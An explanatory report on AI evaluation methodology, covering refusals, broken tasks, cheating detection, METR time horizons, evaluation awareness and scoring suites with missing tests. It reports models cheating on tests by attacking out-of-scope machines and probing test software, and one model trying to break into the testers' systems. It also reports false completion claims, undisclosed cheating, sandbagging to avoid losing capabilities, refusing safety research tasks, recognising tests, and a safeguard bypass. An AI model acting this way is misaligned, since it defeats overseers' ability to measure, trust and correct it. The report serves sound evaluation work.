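An automatic scorer records a refused task as a failed one, so evaluators have to read the transcripts to tell them apart. The AI Security Institute reviewed 6,390 transcripts from nine models that were each given 71 cybersecurity tasks ten times. About 30% of one model's transcripts were unusually long, at around 800 messages. In those transcripts, 95% of the model's messages were variants of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that", which it usually sent through the tool for submitting answers. The institute concluded that it couldn't say whether the model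 could solve the tasks it had not attempted.

Other models gave up less openly. They attempted the task, then stopped using their tools and either declared it impossible or asked the user for help. A search for apologies would miss this, so the institute had another language model label the messages. It is hard to tell whether such a model is unwilling or unable to continue. Evaluators can change the prompt to see whether it continues, and they should report how many attempts the problem affected.

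Anthropic deals with refusals by testing helpful-only versions as well as the release candidate. Its assessment of dangerous capabilities for Claude Opus 4.6 used the highest score that any version achieved. This is cautious, since a capability shown by one version counts even if another version refuses the task.

Broken tasks are common even in established suites. When METR (2026) revised its time-horizon suite in January, it removed 15 of the original 170 tasks and changed the definitions of 40 more, usually because a description was confusing, a task was easy to cheat on, or the scoring had errors. Evaluators who find such a fault should rescore or rerun the affected tasks for every model they compare.

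A test can also be inconclusive because of a fault in the system the developer supplies. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, the AI Security Institute took six hours to develop a method that bypassed the model's cybersecurity safeguards on every malicious request OpenAI had provided. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but the institute could not verify that the final ones worked because the version it received had a configuration problem. The institute's testing therefore shows that the earlier safeguards failed, but does not establish whether the final ones are effective.

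Contamination can happen during a test as well as in training, if the model can find the answers online. If a model answers 80% of a public benchmark's questions correctly but only 55% of new questions that experts consider equally hard, the evaluator should use the 55% figure. A low score on contaminated questions is still informative, because the model did badly despite its advantage.

### Detecting cheating

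The AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, defines cheating as taking a shortcut to the goal that is outside the task's scope or against its rules. Every model the institute examined sometimes tried to cheat on the institute's cybersecurity tests without being prompted to. The models searched the internet for solutions, attacked machines outside the exercise, or probed the testing software for the answer.

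The institute used another language model to read each transcript and find these attempts. It adjusted this monitor to reduce false alarms and tested it on known examples of cheating to estimate how many it missed. Because the monitor may still miss some, the institute presents the cheating rates it measured as lower bounds.

Asking the model whether it cheated is not a good substitute, because models did not consistently admit to cheating and described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either. In other cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

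A broken task can also cause cheating. The institute accidentally made one task impossible to solve. GPT-5.6 Sol ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's testing systems, which set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage. An evaluator who checked only the score would have seen an ordinary failure.

A model's cheating rate on one test suite is a poor guide to its rate on another. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 reports that Sol tried to cheat in 12% of the institute's cybersecurity samples, compared with 15% for GPT-5.5. On METR's software tasks, Sol had the highest detected rate of any public model METR had tested with the same harness. METR thinks the prompts and the wording of the tasks affect how often models cheat. Rates also vary between models, from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok on CheatBench, a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety, according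 to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*.

Evaluators can sometimes correct for cheating without much trouble. According to OpenAI's playbook, METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours after human reviewers removed the successes that came from cheating. The correction made a much larger difference for GPT-5.6 Sol.

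### How METR estimates a time horizon

As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR first estimates how long each task takes a human expert. It usually does this by paying skilled people to attempt the task and averaging the times of those who succeed. The AI model then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. In a simple form, the curve is

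*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the human time, and *β* controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is exactly one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. It measures how difficult the tasks are, and the model usually finishes them much faster than a person would.

GPT-5's horizon, the task length at which it is expected to succeed half the time, was 2 hours and 17 minutes, but its chance of success varied widely between tasks of similar length. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

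The estimate is most reliable when the suite has many tasks on both sides of the horizon. If it has too few long tasks, the estimate depends on extending the curve beyond them, and small differences in the results then matter a great deal. Suppose an evaluator has results only for one-hour and four-hour tasks:

| Success on one-hour tasks | Success on four-hour tasks | Estimated 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
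| 90% | 75% | 16 hours |
| 90% | 80% | 43 hours |
| 90% | 85% | About 720 hours |

Raising the score on the four-hour tasks by ten percentage points increases the estimate 45-fold. Results for a few 40-hour tasks would rule out at least one of these estimates.

Only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's suite take people eight hours or more. METR has measured human times for only 5 of those and relies on estimates for the rest. In May 2026, it added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

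### The three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, and OpenAI had to approve the report before publication. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

| How METR counted cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% interval | What the method assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours | The model couldn't have solved the task honestly |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours | The remaining attempts are representative |
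| As success | Over 270 hours | None given | The model could have solved the task honestly |

Discarding the attempts widened the interval so much because it left no data for several of the long tasks that would have shown where Sol's success rate falls to half. METR calculates its intervals by bootstrapping, repeatedly drawing random sets from its tasks and attempts and fitting the curve to each set. With so few long tasks left, some sets probably contain hardly any failures, so their curves fall to 50% only at extremely long task lengths. The upper limit of 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work, is about 160 times the estimate. For Claude Opus 4.5 on the same suite, METR's upper limit was only 2.3 times the estimate.

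The first estimate has a much narrower interval, but it doesn't account for uncertainty about how METR should have counted cheating. The 100-hour limit made the second estimate inconclusive. Under the same limit, Sol would have passed by the first method and been far over by the third.

METR fixed the first method in advance rather than choosing it to get a particular result, but the method may still measure the wrong thing. It counts cheating as failure, and a model that cheated may have been able to solve the task honestly, in which case 11.3 hours is too low. Counting cheating as success is probably too generous, and it gave a figure far above the 16 hours that the suite can measure reliably. METR therefore didn't consider any of the three figures robust.

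An evaluator could still use the first estimate to set a rough lower bound, provided that the reviewers caught nearly all the cheating. Any cheating attempts they missed would count as successes and push the estimate up. To allow for chance, the bound should be 5 hours, the bottom of the interval, rather than 11.3 hours.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for uncertainty in the human task times widened the intervals by 14%, while accounting for people's failed attempts raised the estimates by 28–47%. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI models, so METR's curve doesn't fit every range equally well. These problems are small compared with the more than 20-fold gap between METR's lowest and highest estimates for Sol.

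METR nevertheless concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. It relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which together suggested that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. This evidence is weaker than a good measurement would have been, because the scores came from the developer and a trend can't show whether a particular model departs from it. But full automation is a high bar, and METR could reasonably judge that Sol fell short of it without knowing whether its time horizon was 20 hours or 60, which the same evidence would not have settled.

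### When the test is too easy

When a model solves nearly every task in a suite, its score shows only that its ability is at least as high as the suite can measure. According to The Decoder, METR reported such a lower bound for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a time horizon of at least 16 hours.

An inconclusive result is a serious problem for a test meant to rule out a danger. Anthropic had set scores below which it could easily conclude that a model was unable to do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. Claude Opus 4.6 roughly reached them. High scores on short tasks don't show that the model can do the whole job, but the tests could no longer rule it out. Anthropic instead relied mainly on staff impressions of the model's work on long, complex tasks and on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom believed the model could fully automate such a job. The employees knew the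 work well, but their opinions are much weaker grounds for ruling out the danger than a test the model clearly fails.

A limited budget can also make a score a lower bound on what a model can do. When the AI Security Institute raised the number of tokens that models could use on simulated cyberattacks from 10 million to 100 million, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest budget. OpenAI's playbook says that evaluators should describe such a result as performance with that harness and budget, not as the model's maximum.

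The best remedy for an inconclusive test is usually harder tasks. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), uses a new set of evaluations. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the set includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff didn't judge any of the designs useful. Such tasks leave room for a model to fail, but people have to score them, which is slower and more subjective.

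### When the model recognises the test

Apollo Research received two early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, on January 24 and January 26, 2026, and Anthropic published the system card in early February. In preliminary tests, Apollo found no egregious misalignment, but the model very often said that it was being tested. Apollo decided not to give a formal assessment because it thought it would learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, which would take a significant amount of time.

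The system card includes a statement, which Apollo helped write, that the testing "should not provide evidence for or against the alignment of Claude Opus 4.6." An evaluator should record this result as "inconclusive". A summary that mentioned only that testers found no egregious misalignment would be true but would make the result look like a pass.

Apollo learned more from testing GPT-5.5. In the sandbagging test described earlier, the model had a reason to score below 50% but answered 99.6% of the questions correctly. Apollo saw signs of suspicion in 52% of these samples, and in some the model explicitly called the test a sandbagging or deception evaluation. Without the incentive, the figure was 0%. Apollo needed the incentive to test for sandbagging, but the incentive seems to have revealed the test to the model.

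The suspicion weakens the result as evidence about sandbagging, but the test firmly establishes that the model could answer the questions, because knowing that it is being tested can't give a model knowledge it lacks. The test also gives some evidence about the 48% of samples in which the model didn't voice much suspicion. Even if every wrong answer came from those samples, the model got at least about 99.2% of them right (1 − 0.004 ÷ 0.48). That evidence is limited, because a model can have suspicions that it doesn't write down.

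Apollo Research also had reason to think its tests could detect sandbagging. *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* reports that GPT-5 underperformed to avoid losing capabilities. GPT-5.5 was the first OpenAI model Apollo had tested that didn't sandbag on any of the relevant tasks. This change from earlier models is informative, though GPT-5.5 might just have been better at recognising the tests.

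In another of Apollo's tests, GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed an impossible programming task in 29% of samples, up from 7% for GPT-5.4. This is a failure whether or not the model suspected it was being tested.

A low rate of stated awareness isn't necessarily reassuring. The AI Security Institute tested an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 over three working days, and the model mentioned being evaluated in only 2.3% of interactions, compared with 11% for Opus 4.5. But when the institute showed the model two conversations and asked which was the evaluation, it was right 80% of the time, compared with 72% for Opus 4.5. The contrast with Apollo's experience also suggests the rate of stated awareness depends heavily on the test.

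Apollo found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned alignment tests in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. OpenAI acknowledges that Sol might be less aware of tests or might only show that awareness less. In one sandbagging test, Sol was completely wrong about the test's purpose in about 70% of samples. A model trying to look good may therefore adapt its behaviour to the wrong purpose, which makes both good and bad results harder to interpret.

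Evaluators can reduce models' awareness of being tested by making tests more realistic. For *Investigating models for misalignment*, the AI Security Institute simulated a coding assistant working inside an AI company. When it ran real work tasks in the simulation, three Claude models couldn't reliably distinguish them from records of actual use. The models could still recognise the tests for misalignment when asked, because the scenarios looked like tests. The institute found no sabotage, but two of the models often refused certain safety research tasks, which left fewer attempts in which they could have sabotaged anything.

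### Whether more access would settle the result

A helpful-only version of the model is most useful when refusals are the problem. A model that attempts every task and still does badly might instead be sandbagging or need better elicitation. A helpful-only version is no help in testing the product's safeguards, because it lacks them.

A model's raw reasoning can show that it refused deliberately, cheated or suspected a test, but reasoning without such signs is much weaker evidence that none of these things happened. Still, the AI Security Institute found that monitors caught GPT-5.6 Sol's hidden unwanted actions more reliably when they could read its reasoning than when they saw only its actions. The institute had full reasoning for Sol but not for GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.4, so OpenAI advises caution with comparisons that rely on reasoning.

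METR had Sol's raw reasoning and a "railfree" version of the model, but still couldn't produce a robust time horizon. The reasoning might show that the model had cheated on a task, but not whether it could have solved the task without cheating. To find that out, METR would have needed to close the loopholes and run the tasks again. It would also have needed harder tasks if the score without cheating turned out to be above 16 hours.

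For evaluation awareness, the most promising extra access is to the model's internals or to records of its real use. Anthropic suppressed Claude Opus 4.6's internal representations of being tested and repeated some of its behavioural audits. An evaluator who sees only the model's text can't do this. METR warns that future models might behave well because they have learned to evade monitoring. It thinks evaluators can't check for this in an ordinary pre-release evaluation, because they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

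## Scoring a suite and comparing models when tests are missing

Readers usually want a total for each model so that they can compare models. Suppose the evaluator with forty tests gets clear results on the closed model, A, from all 32 that need only a customer's interface. A passes 28 of these and fails 4. The evaluator does not run the other eight, because the developer refused access for five and the evaluator never asked for access for three. The evaluator also runs all forty tests on B, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), and B passes 32.

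| Model | Passed | Failed | Not run | Score on the tests that ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 28 | 4 | 8 | 87.5% |
| B | 32 | 8 | 0 | 80% |

A and B each passed 28 of the 32 tests that ran on both models. A's headline score is 7.5 percentage points higher only because the evaluator could run eight more tests on B, and B failed four of them.

### What each score assumes

The 87.5% score is a complete-case score, which leaves out every test without a result. It is accurate for the 32 tests that have results, but using it as an estimate for the whole suite means assuming that A would have passed the eight missing tests at the same rate, which is seven of the eight.

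Imputation means filling in a missing result with an estimate. The evaluator could use any of several estimates, and which model is ahead depends on which one they choose.

| Treatment of A's eight missing tests | Passes this assumes among the eight | A's score | A compared with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as passes | 8 | 90% | Ahead |
| Leave them out | 7 | 87.5% | Ahead |
| Copy B's results | 4 | 80% | Tied |
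| Count them as failures | 0 | 70% | Behind |

There is no standard way to choose. *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options* (2021) found no guidance on the question, and noted that many benchmark studies don't report how they handled missing values. One rule in use fills in the worst possible value when a method has failed in more than 20% of its runs. Suppose the evaluator adopted this rule and filled in the average otherwise. Exactly 20% of A's tests are missing, so A would score 87.5%. If one of its passes had also gone missing, all the missing tests would count as failures and A would score 67.5%.

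The same paper proposes giving missing tests a value that falls gradually as more results go missing, which avoids the sudden drop. If zero is the lowest value, each of A's missing tests would count as 0.7 of a pass (0.8 × 0.875), giving a total of 84%. This total still depends on a guess about the eight missing tests.

### Why access gaps are not random

If a power cut had stopped eight tests at random, leaving them out of the score would be reasonable. Statisticians call such results "missing completely at random" because the reason they are missing is unrelated to what they would have been.

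Evaluators design many deeper-access tests to find problems that ordinary prompting misses, such as dangerous knowledge that comes back after retraining. B passed 87.5% of the tests that needed only an interface but 50% of the others. Statisticians can often correct for a difference like this by comparing models within each type of test, but A has no results from the deeper-access tests. B's lower pass rate on them suggests that they may be harder, but A is a different model and might score differently.

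The developer may also have run similar tests itself and refused access because of what it found. In that case, whether a result is missing depends on what the result would have been. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) explains that researchers generally can't estimate this dependence from the data, because they would need the missing results.

The evaluator can still make the weaker assumption that the missing tests would be no easier for A than the ones that ran. A would then pass at most seven of the eight, so its score on the full suite would be at most 87.5%, which is its headline score.

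### Worst-case and best-case bounds

The evaluator can avoid guessing by reporting the lowest and highest scores that the missing results allow. This is a simple case of partial identification, an approach associated with the economist Charles Manski. *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) describes partial identification as finding the range of values compatible with the data and assumptions when these don't determine a single value.

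Let *c* be the coverage, the share of planned and applicable tests that gave a pass or a fail, and let *s* be the pass rate on those tests. Then

lowest possible score = *c* × *s*

highest possible score = *c* × *s* + (1 − *c*)

For A, the lowest score is 0.8 × 0.875, or 70%, and the highest is 20 points more, or 90%. *Optimizing Patient Placement in Normal Care Units* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to hospital patients. Nobody can observe how a patient would have fared under a different placement, so the calculation sets that outcome first to 0 and then to 1.

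The range is always as wide as the share of tests that is missing. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* shows that no valid method can narrow it without more information or assumptions. The two lines above are enough to calculate the range for a suite of pass-or-fail tests, but more complicated measurements may need special methods. For example, *Partial Identification under Imperfect Measurement* (2026) starts with a range that is too wide and tightens it without excluding any value that the data allow.

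B's 80% is in the middle of A's range, so the order of the two models is undecided. A would be ahead if it passed at least five of the missing tests, tied if it passed four, and behind if it passed fewer. Even if A had passed all 32 of its tests, it would not have been guaranteed a lead, because B passed 32 tests in total.

The bounds also help the evaluator decide what access to ask for. If the developer allowed the five tests it had refused and A passed them all, A would be ahead whatever happened on the other three. If A failed all five, it would be behind.

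An inconclusive test counts the same as one that didn't run, because either could have been a pass or a fail. The original evaluator got clear results on 27 of its 40 tests. If all 27 were passes, its model's pass rate would be between 67.5% and 100%.

### Comparing models on shared tests

On the 32 shared tests, A and B tie at 87.5%. This comparison requires no assumption about the missing results, but it applies only to the shared tests. The tie may also hide a real difference, because A's four failures might be on tests of cyberattacks and B's four on tests of bias.

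Comparing models only on the tests they share works well for two models but badly for many. If five closed models each lacked eight tests out of forty, with no overlap, no test would have run on all five. The evaluator could compare the models two at a time, but each comparison would use a different set of tests, and the results might be circular, with the first model beating the second, the second beating the third, and the third beating the first.

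*Towards More Robust NLP System Evaluation* (2023) proposes combining rankings instead of scores, so that tests with missing results can still contribute. Suppose a test ranks B above another model, C, but didn't run on A. Three complete rankings fit that result, with A first, second or third. If an evaluator gives them equal weight, A's average position is second. This method uses the test's result for B and C, but it places A in the middle without evidence.

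### What COMPL-AI does with closed models

COMPL-AI is a suite of benchmarks that translates parts of the EU's AI Act into tests of language models. Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues (2024), in *COMPL-AI Framework*, ran it on nine open models and three closed ones. They couldn't run some benchmarks on the closed models, partly because of limits in the developers' interfaces. They marked the missing results "N/A" and left them out of the averages. They used one symbol to flag averages with missing results and another to flag averages that included scores copied from developers' reports or official evaluations.

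Missing results are marked accurately, but the averages still aren't comparable. The suite's requirement for the absence of bias has three benchmarks. One of them, RedditBias, which measures bias towards sensitive groups, didn't run on any closed model. The last column below averages the two benchmarks that ran on every model.

| Model | RedditBias | BBQ | BOLD | Published average | Average of BBQ and BOLD |
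|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (closed) | N/A | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.805 |
| Llama 3-8B (open) | 0.785 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.815 |
| Llama 3-70B (open) | 0.596 | 0.94 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.835 |
| Llama 2-70B (open) | 0.352 | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.835 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo ranked fourth of the twelve models on the published average, but on the two shared benchmarks it tied for last with Yi-34B, an open model, about 0.01 behind the next models. Leaving RedditBias out of the closed models' averages favoured them because it was much harder than the other two benchmarks. The nine open models averaged 0.61 on RedditBias and 0.83 on the other two.

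The gap was larger for Claude 3 Opus on robustness, where only two of five benchmarks ran. Its published average of 0.81 was the second highest. If each of the three missing scores could be anything from 0 to 1, its average could fall between 0.33 and 0.93, a range that includes the scores of all eleven other models.

GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus had the two highest overall scores, but both were missing results for some benchmarks. The table therefore can't establish that they were the best models, though they may well have been. Guldimann and colleagues stress that they did not intend to produce a public leaderboard or a ranking.

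COMPL-AI scores some missing features as zero. The AI Act requires developers to make generated text detectable, and all twelve models scored 0 because none offered a watermark that the researchers could test. That zero is a finding about the models, since a watermark that nobody can check doesn't meet the requirement. For training data, the researchers had no evidence to score because they couldn't access any model's data, so they marked that benchmark "N/A" and excluded it.

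ETH Zurich, INSAIT and LatticeFlow AI's *COMPL-AI* describes the current version of the suite, which now has a public leaderboard. This version scores several benchmarks from the model's written answers instead of the probabilities it assigns to answers, so those benchmarks need less access to the model. It no longer includes RedditBias. These changes should leave fewer missing scores for closed models, but a redesigned benchmark can measure something different, and the maintainers warn against comparing scores from the two versions.

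### When a missing result counts as a failure

Other suites treat missing results differently. Qin and colleagues count any unavailable result as a failure, while Stenstrom and colleagues count failed responses as failures but not tasks that a service doesn't support.

Whether failed responses are counted affects the order of the models. When Stenstrom and colleagues dropped them, GPT-5.6 Luna rose from fifth place to first, although it had given valid responses to 117 of the 128 tasks and the original leader to 127. Luna's eleven failures matter to a company choosing a system to use, so removing them would be misleading.

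They also worked through an invented case in which one system couldn't run two groups of tasks. Counting those groups as zero gave it a score of 57.40 and put it in tenth place, based on failures nobody had measured. All eleven real systems supported every group, so the study provides no data on how the rule for unsupported tasks works in practice.

Counting missing results as failures isn't always the strict option. In *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage*, Chen (2026) studied a method for checking whether two online services run models from the same family. The method sends the same 30 texts to both services and compares the token counts they report. If the counts differ by a constant amount, the models are classed as probably related.

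Chen set the threshold on 12 pairs of services, all of which the method classified correctly. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of related and unrelated pairs it classified correctly, was therefore 1.00. Of another 12 pairs, held out for testing, only six gave usable results, a coverage of 0.50. The other six failed because of rate limits, account restrictions or missing token counts. Among the usable pairs, the method correctly classified two of the four related pairs and both unrelated ones.

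Chen recorded the six missing results as null instead of zero, because a zero would have meant that the services had been compared and found different. Two of the six pairs with missing results were related and four were unrelated, so the possible results on all 12 pairs are easy to calculate.

| Treatment of the six missing pairs | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Leave them out | 0.75 |
| Treat them as "not related" | 0.67 |
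| Assume the method would get all six wrong | 0.33 |
| Assume the method would get all six right | 0.83 |

In the second row, four failures to get any data count as correct answers.

The bounds are wide, but they show that the method would not have matched the perfect score from development even if it had been right about all six missing pairs. Six usable pairs are still too few to estimate its accuracy well. Under Chen's intervals, the true recognition rate for related pairs could be anywhere from 15% to 85%.

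### Recomputing a score from the records

A reader who disagrees with how an evaluator treated missing results can try a different treatment if the evaluator kept enough records. Qin and Tong (2026), in *What Does an Evaluation License?*, checked whether this was possible for Inspect Evals, a public collection of evaluations that run on the AI Security Institute's Inspect software. For each of 124 evaluations from one fixed version of the collection, they tried to reconstruct a past claim from the public records.

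Only 14 had enough evidence. For each of the other 110, Qin and Tong recorded the first thing that was missing and the least that would be needed to continue. They did not estimate any missing results. Seven of the 110 belonged to a separate random sample. Among the other 103, the reasons were:

| First thing missing | Evaluations |
|---|---|
| Sources or results that could be reliably linked together | 47 |
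| Outputs from different systems on the same tasks | 35 |
| Records of the decisions made by an AI judge | 9 |
| Other, including unclear claims and rules for missing results | 12 |

Most of these evaluations may still work. But rerunning one produces new results, possibly from a changed model or judge, and can't confirm how the old ones were calculated. Qin and Tong warn that their count covers only this version of the collection and shouldn't be read as a rate for AI evaluations in general.

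AgentDojo tests whether attackers can hijack an AI agent by hiding instructions in the material it reads. A lower attack success rate is better, but an evaluator can calculate several rates from the same recorded attacks, depending on which runs count and how the evaluator combines them.

| How the rate is calculated | Claude 3.5 | Gemini 2.0 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 1.1% | 20.8% | 27.2% |
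| Over all runs | 1.1% | 14.1% | 27.2% |
| Conditional on the agent's usefulness | 1.3% | 32.0% | 19.7% |

Claude comes first under every method Qin and Tong considered, but the third method reverses the order of Gemini and GPT-4o-mini. They accepted the first two methods for their main analysis and treated the third as disputed, so an evaluator could reasonably reject it.

Some comparisons can therefore be settled even when the full ranking is uncertain. Suppose a third model ran all forty tests in the example and passed 24, or 60%. A is ahead of it on this suite, because A's lowest possible score is 70%. The evaluator can report that both A and B beat the third model without ranking A against B.

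### Adding severity weights

So far, every test has counted equally, but helping with a biological weapon is much worse than occasionally inventing a citation. An evaluator can give more weight to tests of more serious risks. Suppose one of A's eight missing tests covers a severe risk, and each of the other 39 tests has a weight of 1.

| Weight of the severe test | A's score on the tests that ran | A's lowest and highest possible scores | Share of total weight tested |
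|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.5% | 70–90% | 80% |
| 5 | 87.5% | 64–91% | 73% |
| 20 | 87.5% | 47–93% | 54% |
| 100 | 87.5% | 20–97% | 23% |

The severe test has the most weight, but a complete-case score leaves it out because it didn't run, so the headline score is the same whatever weight that test is given. With a weight of 20, the missing test would count as much as 20 ordinary passes.

If B had failed the severe test, its score at that weight would be 54%, and A would appear far safer at 87.5%. But the evaluator would know only that B has the problem, not whether A has it too.

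The same point holds if the evaluator considers expected harm. Suppose it judges that failing the severe test is 1,000 times as bad as failing an ordinary one, and that A has a 5% chance of failing it. The untested risk is then as serious as 50 ordinary failures, which is more than the number of tests in the suite. Both numbers are judgements, and other evaluators could choose very different ones. Reporting each severe test separately is safer, because then no number of ordinary passes can hide a failure or a missing result.

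Leaving a test out of a simple average gives the remaining tests more weight, usually without anyone deciding that they should have it. COMPL-AI's robustness requirement averages five benchmarks, so each normally counts for a fifth. Only two of them ran for Claude 3 Opus, so each counted for half.

### What to print beside the total

An evaluator that publishes a total should give readers enough information to see how much the missing tests could change it. For A and B, this information fits in a small table.

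| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the tests that ran | 87.5% (28 of 32) | 80% (32 of 40) |
| Coverage | 80% (32 of 40) | 100% (40 of 40) |
| Lowest and highest possible scores | 70–90% | 80% |
| Score on the 32 shared tests | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Not run: developer refused access | 5 | 0 |
| Not run: evaluator didn't request access | 3 | 0 |
| Inconclusive | 0 | 0 |
| Severe risks with no result | 1 | 0 |

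If there is room for only one line, counts are more useful than a percentage because readers can calculate any of the scores from them. An evaluator could write, for example, "28 passed, 4 failed, 8 not run (5 refused, 3 not requested)".

The evaluator should also list the tests it marked "not applicable", since these are left out of the coverage calculation. If A's eight missing tests were relabelled "not applicable", A's score would still be 87.5%, but its coverage would rise to 100% and its bounds would disappear.

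The bounds account only for missing results, so they don't show whether the systems would rank in the same order on another set of similar tests. Stenstrom and colleagues had no unsupported tasks, and their top two systems were 0.97 points apart. When they repeatedly resampled the tasks, the 95% interval for that difference ran from −2.13 to 4.26 points, so they reported the two systems as a group instead of naming a winner.

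## Reporting what was not tested

An evaluator who reports a line such as "28 passed, 4 failed, 8 not run" also needs to explain which risks the missing tests concerned, what access the developer refused and how much control the developer had over the report. The summary is the best place for this, because many readers won't read any further.

### What to put in the report

Take the evaluator that got clear results on 27 of its forty tests, all of them passes. Its report could cover eight items, in this order:

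| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| The claim | The product doesn't give dangerous help with biological weapons when users ask for it |
| The exact system | Version of 3 March, through the customer interface, filters on, no web search |
| Access received | 1,000 queries a day for ten business days |
| Access requested and refused | The weights; the developer cited security |
| Tests without a clear result | Not run: 5 access refused, 3 access never requested, 2 out of time, 1 missing file. Inconclusive: 2 |
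| Effect of each gap | No conclusion about what the model could do after retraining |
| Redactions | One sentence about the filters, which doesn't affect the conclusions |
| Control over publication | The developer could remove trade secrets but couldn't block the report |

The description of the system should be detailed enough for readers to tell whether they are using the same one. Brundage and colleagues point out that a developer can change how a product behaves without changing the weights, for example by relaxing a filter, adding a tool or sending some requests to a different model. They want each conclusion to include the conditions it depends on and the changes that would require new tests. The conclusion in the table would no longer apply if the developer relaxed the filters.

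An evaluation report needs to itemise the access the evaluators had and lacked, including anything they never requested, because "limited access" could mean anything from a short testing period to a refusal to share the weights.

Some gaps in testing also weaken the results of tests that did run. This evaluator never requested the activations that might have shown whether the model recognised that it was being tested. The report should mention this gap beside every pass that depends on the model behaving normally, as well as in the list of tests that didn't run.

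*Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes an early statement about OpenAI's GPT-4 that gave the gaps in testing together with their effect on the conclusion. According to the statement, ARC, the research centre where METR began, would need to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning before anyone could reliably judge the launched model's risky capabilities.

### A model statement and three misleading ones

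The evaluator's summary of its biological weapons tests might read:

> We tested whether Example-2 gives dangerous help with biological weapons when users ask for it. We used the version of 3 March through the ordinary customer interface, with its filters on, for ten business days. The model gave no such help in response to 300 different requests, so we are 95% confident that it does so for fewer than 1% of requests like these. We also planned five tests of whether retraining would bring out dangerous knowledge, but we could not run them because the developer refused us access to the weights, citing security. We therefore have no view on what the model could do after retraining, and this report does not support a decision to offer fine-tuning. The developer had no right to block publication. It removed one sentence about its filters, which does not affect our conclusions.

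Evaluators are more likely to leave out the warning about fine-tuning than any other part. Without it, a reader has to work out which decisions the missing tests would have informed.

By contrast, the sentence "No evidence of biological risk was found" is accurate, but it would also be accurate if the evaluator had run no tests. The evaluator ran none of the five retraining tests. A reassuring sentence isn't evidence of safety if it would still be true without any testing.

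An evaluator could also accurately report that the model passed every test that gave a clear result. But 13 of the 40 tests gave no clear result, so presenting this as a 100% pass rate could greatly overstate the model's pass rate for the whole suite.

A third misleading wording is "Fine-tuning was outside the scope of this evaluation". The evaluator planned five fine-tuning tests and asked for the weights, so this wording makes the developer's refusal look like the evaluator's choice. It would be fair only if the evaluator had never planned to test fine-tuning.

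### What published guidance covers

Most guidance on evaluation reports focuses on tests that ran. AEF-1 (Stosz and colleagues, 2025) is the closest thing to a common standard for outside evaluations, and the AI Evaluator Forum recommends it as a basis for contracts with developers. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard's minimum conditions: the evaluator needs at least open-ended query access, enough computing power and time, and control over the scope, the methods and the presentation of results. According to Brundage and colleagues, the standard also covers disclosure of the evaluator's identity, the scope, limits on access, constraints on publication and conflicts of interest. An evaluator that disclosed all of these would reveal any lack of access to the model's weights, but not necessarily which tests it had to drop as a result.

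OpenAI's playbook lists six items for future standards: the claim, the content of the evaluation, the tested system, the budget, the elicitation methods and the validity checks. None covers access that a developer refused or tests that couldn't be run. The evaluator in the example could complete all six items for its direct requests without mentioning retraining. The omission is understandable because OpenAI was writing about how to make a result valid. But developers are also the ones who refuse access, and a standard with only these six items would let their refusals go unreported.

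*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government's department for innovation and industry (ISED), proposes that evaluators disclose their purpose, methods, the model and its settings, the limitations of the results, and conflicts of interest. A careful evaluator would include missing tests among the limitations, but the paper's detailed advice on limitations concerns matters such as confidence intervals, tests that have become too easy, and errors by automatic scorers.

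The Canadian post belongs to a series by members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes. The network's first guidance document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, was ready for its July 2026 meeting in Seoul, according to AISI (2026). It covers tests that a computer scores automatically. It recommends that evaluators specify what they are measuring and acknowledge any aspects they exclude, which could include aspects they lacked the access to test. But its scope excludes interpreting results, testing safeguards and testing how a model tends to behave, so it gives little help with deciding how a missing retraining test should limit a conclusion.

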